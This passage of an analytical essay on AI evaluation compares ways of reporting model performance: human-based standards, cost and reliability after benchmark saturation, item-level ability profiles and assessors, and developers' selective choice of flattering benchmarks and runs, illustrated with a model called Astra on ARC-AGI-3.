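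Block avoids the same mistake. He imagines Martians who behave just like people but process information quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects that the lookup machine echoes its programmers, a much narrower complaint than that it is unlike a human.

One defense of the human standard is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and that models learn from text people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they don't think a system must share the details of those abilities. If a definition requires a human brain, no machine can meet it, so there is nothing left to test.

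Human ability is also easy to exaggerate when it is used as a standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

On ConceptARC, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. "Unintended" here means that the model's rule differed from the one the human designer had in mind. Researchers in Mitchell's camp can justify that comparison because they want to measure humanlike abstraction. For any broader claim about ability, it is better to use Millière and Rathkopf's standard, which is whether the method works on new cases. Many of the unintended rules failed that test too.

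### Measures for people who will use the system

Nadgir and colleagues, a team that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, write mainly for researchers and for developers who build on other companies' models. Their case comes down to this:

1. People who choose a system need to know what it costs, whether it is reliable and whether it helps them.
2. Systems with the same accuracy can differ in all of these.
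3. A harder benchmark that reports only accuracy leaves out the same information.
4. So evaluators should report these things directly, and keep using a benchmark after its accuracy scores stop separating the best systems.

"Accuracy saturation" is the point at which the top systems' accuracies are statistically indistinguishable. The usual response is "retire-and-replace", which means dropping the benchmark for a new one. For example, ARC-AGI-1 gave way to ARC-AGI-2 and then ARC-AGI-3, and the general knowledge test MMLU gave way to MMLU-Pro.

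On CORE-Bench, two agents with equal accuracy differed in cost by roughly 60%. Saturation made faults easier to find, because weaker agents had never got far enough into the tasks to discover the shortcuts or run into the wrong answer keys.

Measuring usefulness requires a test with people. In the team's small experiment, reproducing a paper by hand took about twice as long as doing it with an agent. The agent did everything after the initial set-up in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, and people stepped in during the other six. Participants said it helped prepare the software in all 25. But the team had no independently verified results for these papers, so the experiment measured how fast people finished but not how often they were right, which a buyer would also want to know.

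ARC Prize argues, with good reason, that it has to replace its benchmarks as AI advances. A cost comparison on easy tasks might not hold on hard ones, where a cheap system may fail altogether. Old benchmarks also leak into training data, which is part of why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

Nadgir and colleagues can accept most of this. They don't object to harder tests, and they say that retiring old ones may suit developers who compete on accuracy. Their own benchmark needs regular repair, and they plan to update it as they find new faults. But they oppose throwing away information that users still need. Someone with a thousand routine papers to reproduce learns more from the cost of CORE-Bench runs than from accuracy on a harder test, as long as the old tasks still resemble the work.

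### Results for every item

A fifth group asks for more detail instead of a different headline:

1. An average score depends on the mix of tasks in the benchmark.
2. A user's own tasks usually have a different mix.
3. Results for each item, with a description of what the item requires, let a user estimate the score for another mix.
4. So evaluators should publish those results.

Suppose a system solves 90% of puzzles with one rule and 30% of puzzles with two. On a benchmark with 80 puzzles of the first kind and 20 of the second, it scores 78%. A user whose work has the opposite mix should expect 42%. The user needs the item results to calculate this, because the published 78% combines both kinds of puzzle.

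In 2023, Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to publish results for each item as well as in total. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use such results to build ability profiles in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026).

The researchers first have GPT-4o use written rubrics to rate how much each test item demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. They separately rate features that can distort a score, such as the amount of text, how unusual the question is and how hard the answer is to guess. They then work out a model's level on each scale from how its success changes as that demand rises. Finally, they train a predictor called an assessor, which uses a new item's demands to estimate the chance that the model will solve it.

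For example, a model might usually succeed on items up to level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in chemistry. It will probably solve an item that needs level 3 reasoning and level 1 chemistry, and probably fail one that needs level 3 in both. We can predict this even if no benchmark contained that combination. Scores on several benchmarks can't support this prediction, because 70% on one test and 70% on another aren't on a common scale.

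Older methods, which compare benchmark scores across many models, predict less. Zhou and colleagues describe two such analyses. Burnell and others found that three underlying factors explained much of the variation in scores, while Ilić and others found a single general factor. Researchers have to work out afterwards what these factors mean. Zhou and colleagues say that neither analysis can predict results for a new model or task, beyond a rough guess based on the abilities the task seems to require.

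An assessor's predictions are useful only if they are accurate on tasks unlike those it learned from. Zhou and colleagues check whether the predicted chances match actual success rates, as one would for a weather forecast, and they study how much of the models' behaviour is unpredictable. Some unpredictability is unavoidable. If a model solves an item on 70% of attempts, even the best yes-or-no forecast of a single attempt will be right only 70% of the time.

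The approach relies on the rubrics, which could miss whatever makes a task hard for a machine. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every scheme for dividing up abilities reflects a culture. Publishing the test questions also gives developers material to train on. An evaluator can reduce that risk by releasing the demand ratings and the right-or-wrong results without the questions, though outsiders then can't check the ratings.

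### Three questions behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement over which measures matter comes from people wanting to know different things. An evaluator who wants to predict how a system will do on new tasks needs controlled tests and item-level results, plus Chollet's measure if the system will have to learn as it goes. A customer choosing a system needs to know its cost, its reliability and, ideally, how it did in a trial with real users. An evaluator who wants to find out what the most capable user could achieve should spend heavily, use the best harness available and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

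The results view is most useful for the third question. In an earlier example, a system solved 20% of tasks on one attempt and 83% within eight attempts. A customer who can't check the answers gets the 20% rate, but a hostile government that can check them would get 83%, so a safety evaluator should report the higher figure.

Nadgir and colleagues agree that using more compute helps researchers who want to find a model's upper limits. The other positions also overlap. Mitchell lists among her publications a 2026 paper with Beger and Yi on measuring skill acquisition in abstract reasoning, which is Chollet's subject.

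Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a case where the measures conflict. At maximum effort with the provider's harness, the model needed only about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. The same run cost about $315 per game, while a human tester who completed a game received about $18. Astra is therefore about twice as efficient as people in actions, and people are about 18 times as efficient in dollars. Each position would put something different first:

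| Position | What it would report about Astra |
| --- | --- |
| The result is what counts | The best score, 99.9% |
| Skill acquisition | 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, with a warning about unknown training |
| Competence and performance | Both harness scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and a test of which feature explains the gap |
| Users' needs | $315 per game, and the results of repeated runs |
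| Item-level results | The outcome of every level in both harnesses |

All of these reports would be true, but each could leave out something important. A reader who saw only the first would not know that the score depends on the harness, and a reader who saw only the fourth might miss a large advance in how quickly a machine can figure out an unfamiliar game.

### Choosing the flattering measure

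More measures also give a developer more results to choose from when advertising a system. If two systems are equally good and chance alone decides which one leads on each of five unrelated measures, each system has a 97% chance of leading on at least one (1 − 0.5^5). Each company will almost certainly have a lead to advertise. Real measures are related, which lowers this chance, but companies can raise it by also choosing among benchmarks, harnesses and effort settings.

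ARC Prize's table for Astra lists 12 scores for one model on one benchmark, from 17.5% to 99.9%. OpenAI led its launch with the highest score. TNW reports that the company declared the AGI era based on that figure and revised five published metrics after the launch. A revision may be an honest correction, but most people have already read the first number by then.

Developers can also choose which of several runs to report. Scores from identical runs of NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. A developer who ran it five times and published the best result would gain about 2.3 points on average without improving the system.

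One remedy is to set the conditions before the test, as ARC Prize does by publishing its testing policy and code. This works well when an outside organisation runs the test, but a developer that tests in private can write down a rule in advance and still leave out results it dislikes.

Readers can better judge the reported numbers when papers disclose more, including the matched budgets that McFadyen and colleagues recommend and the token counts that Kapoor and colleagues ask for. Nadgir and colleagues have released their code, data and logs, which is even more useful because other researchers can calculate measures that the original team didn't think of.

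Combining all the measures into one official score would be a poor remedy, because someone would have to set the weights, as with the LAPITHS score for human-like thinking. Developers would argue for weights that favour their systems.

Even complete logs cover only the runs that a developer releases. If a company tries 20 benchmarks and publishes results for five, outsiders can find out how the model does on the other 15 only by running them themselves. That takes access to the model and money, and one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000.
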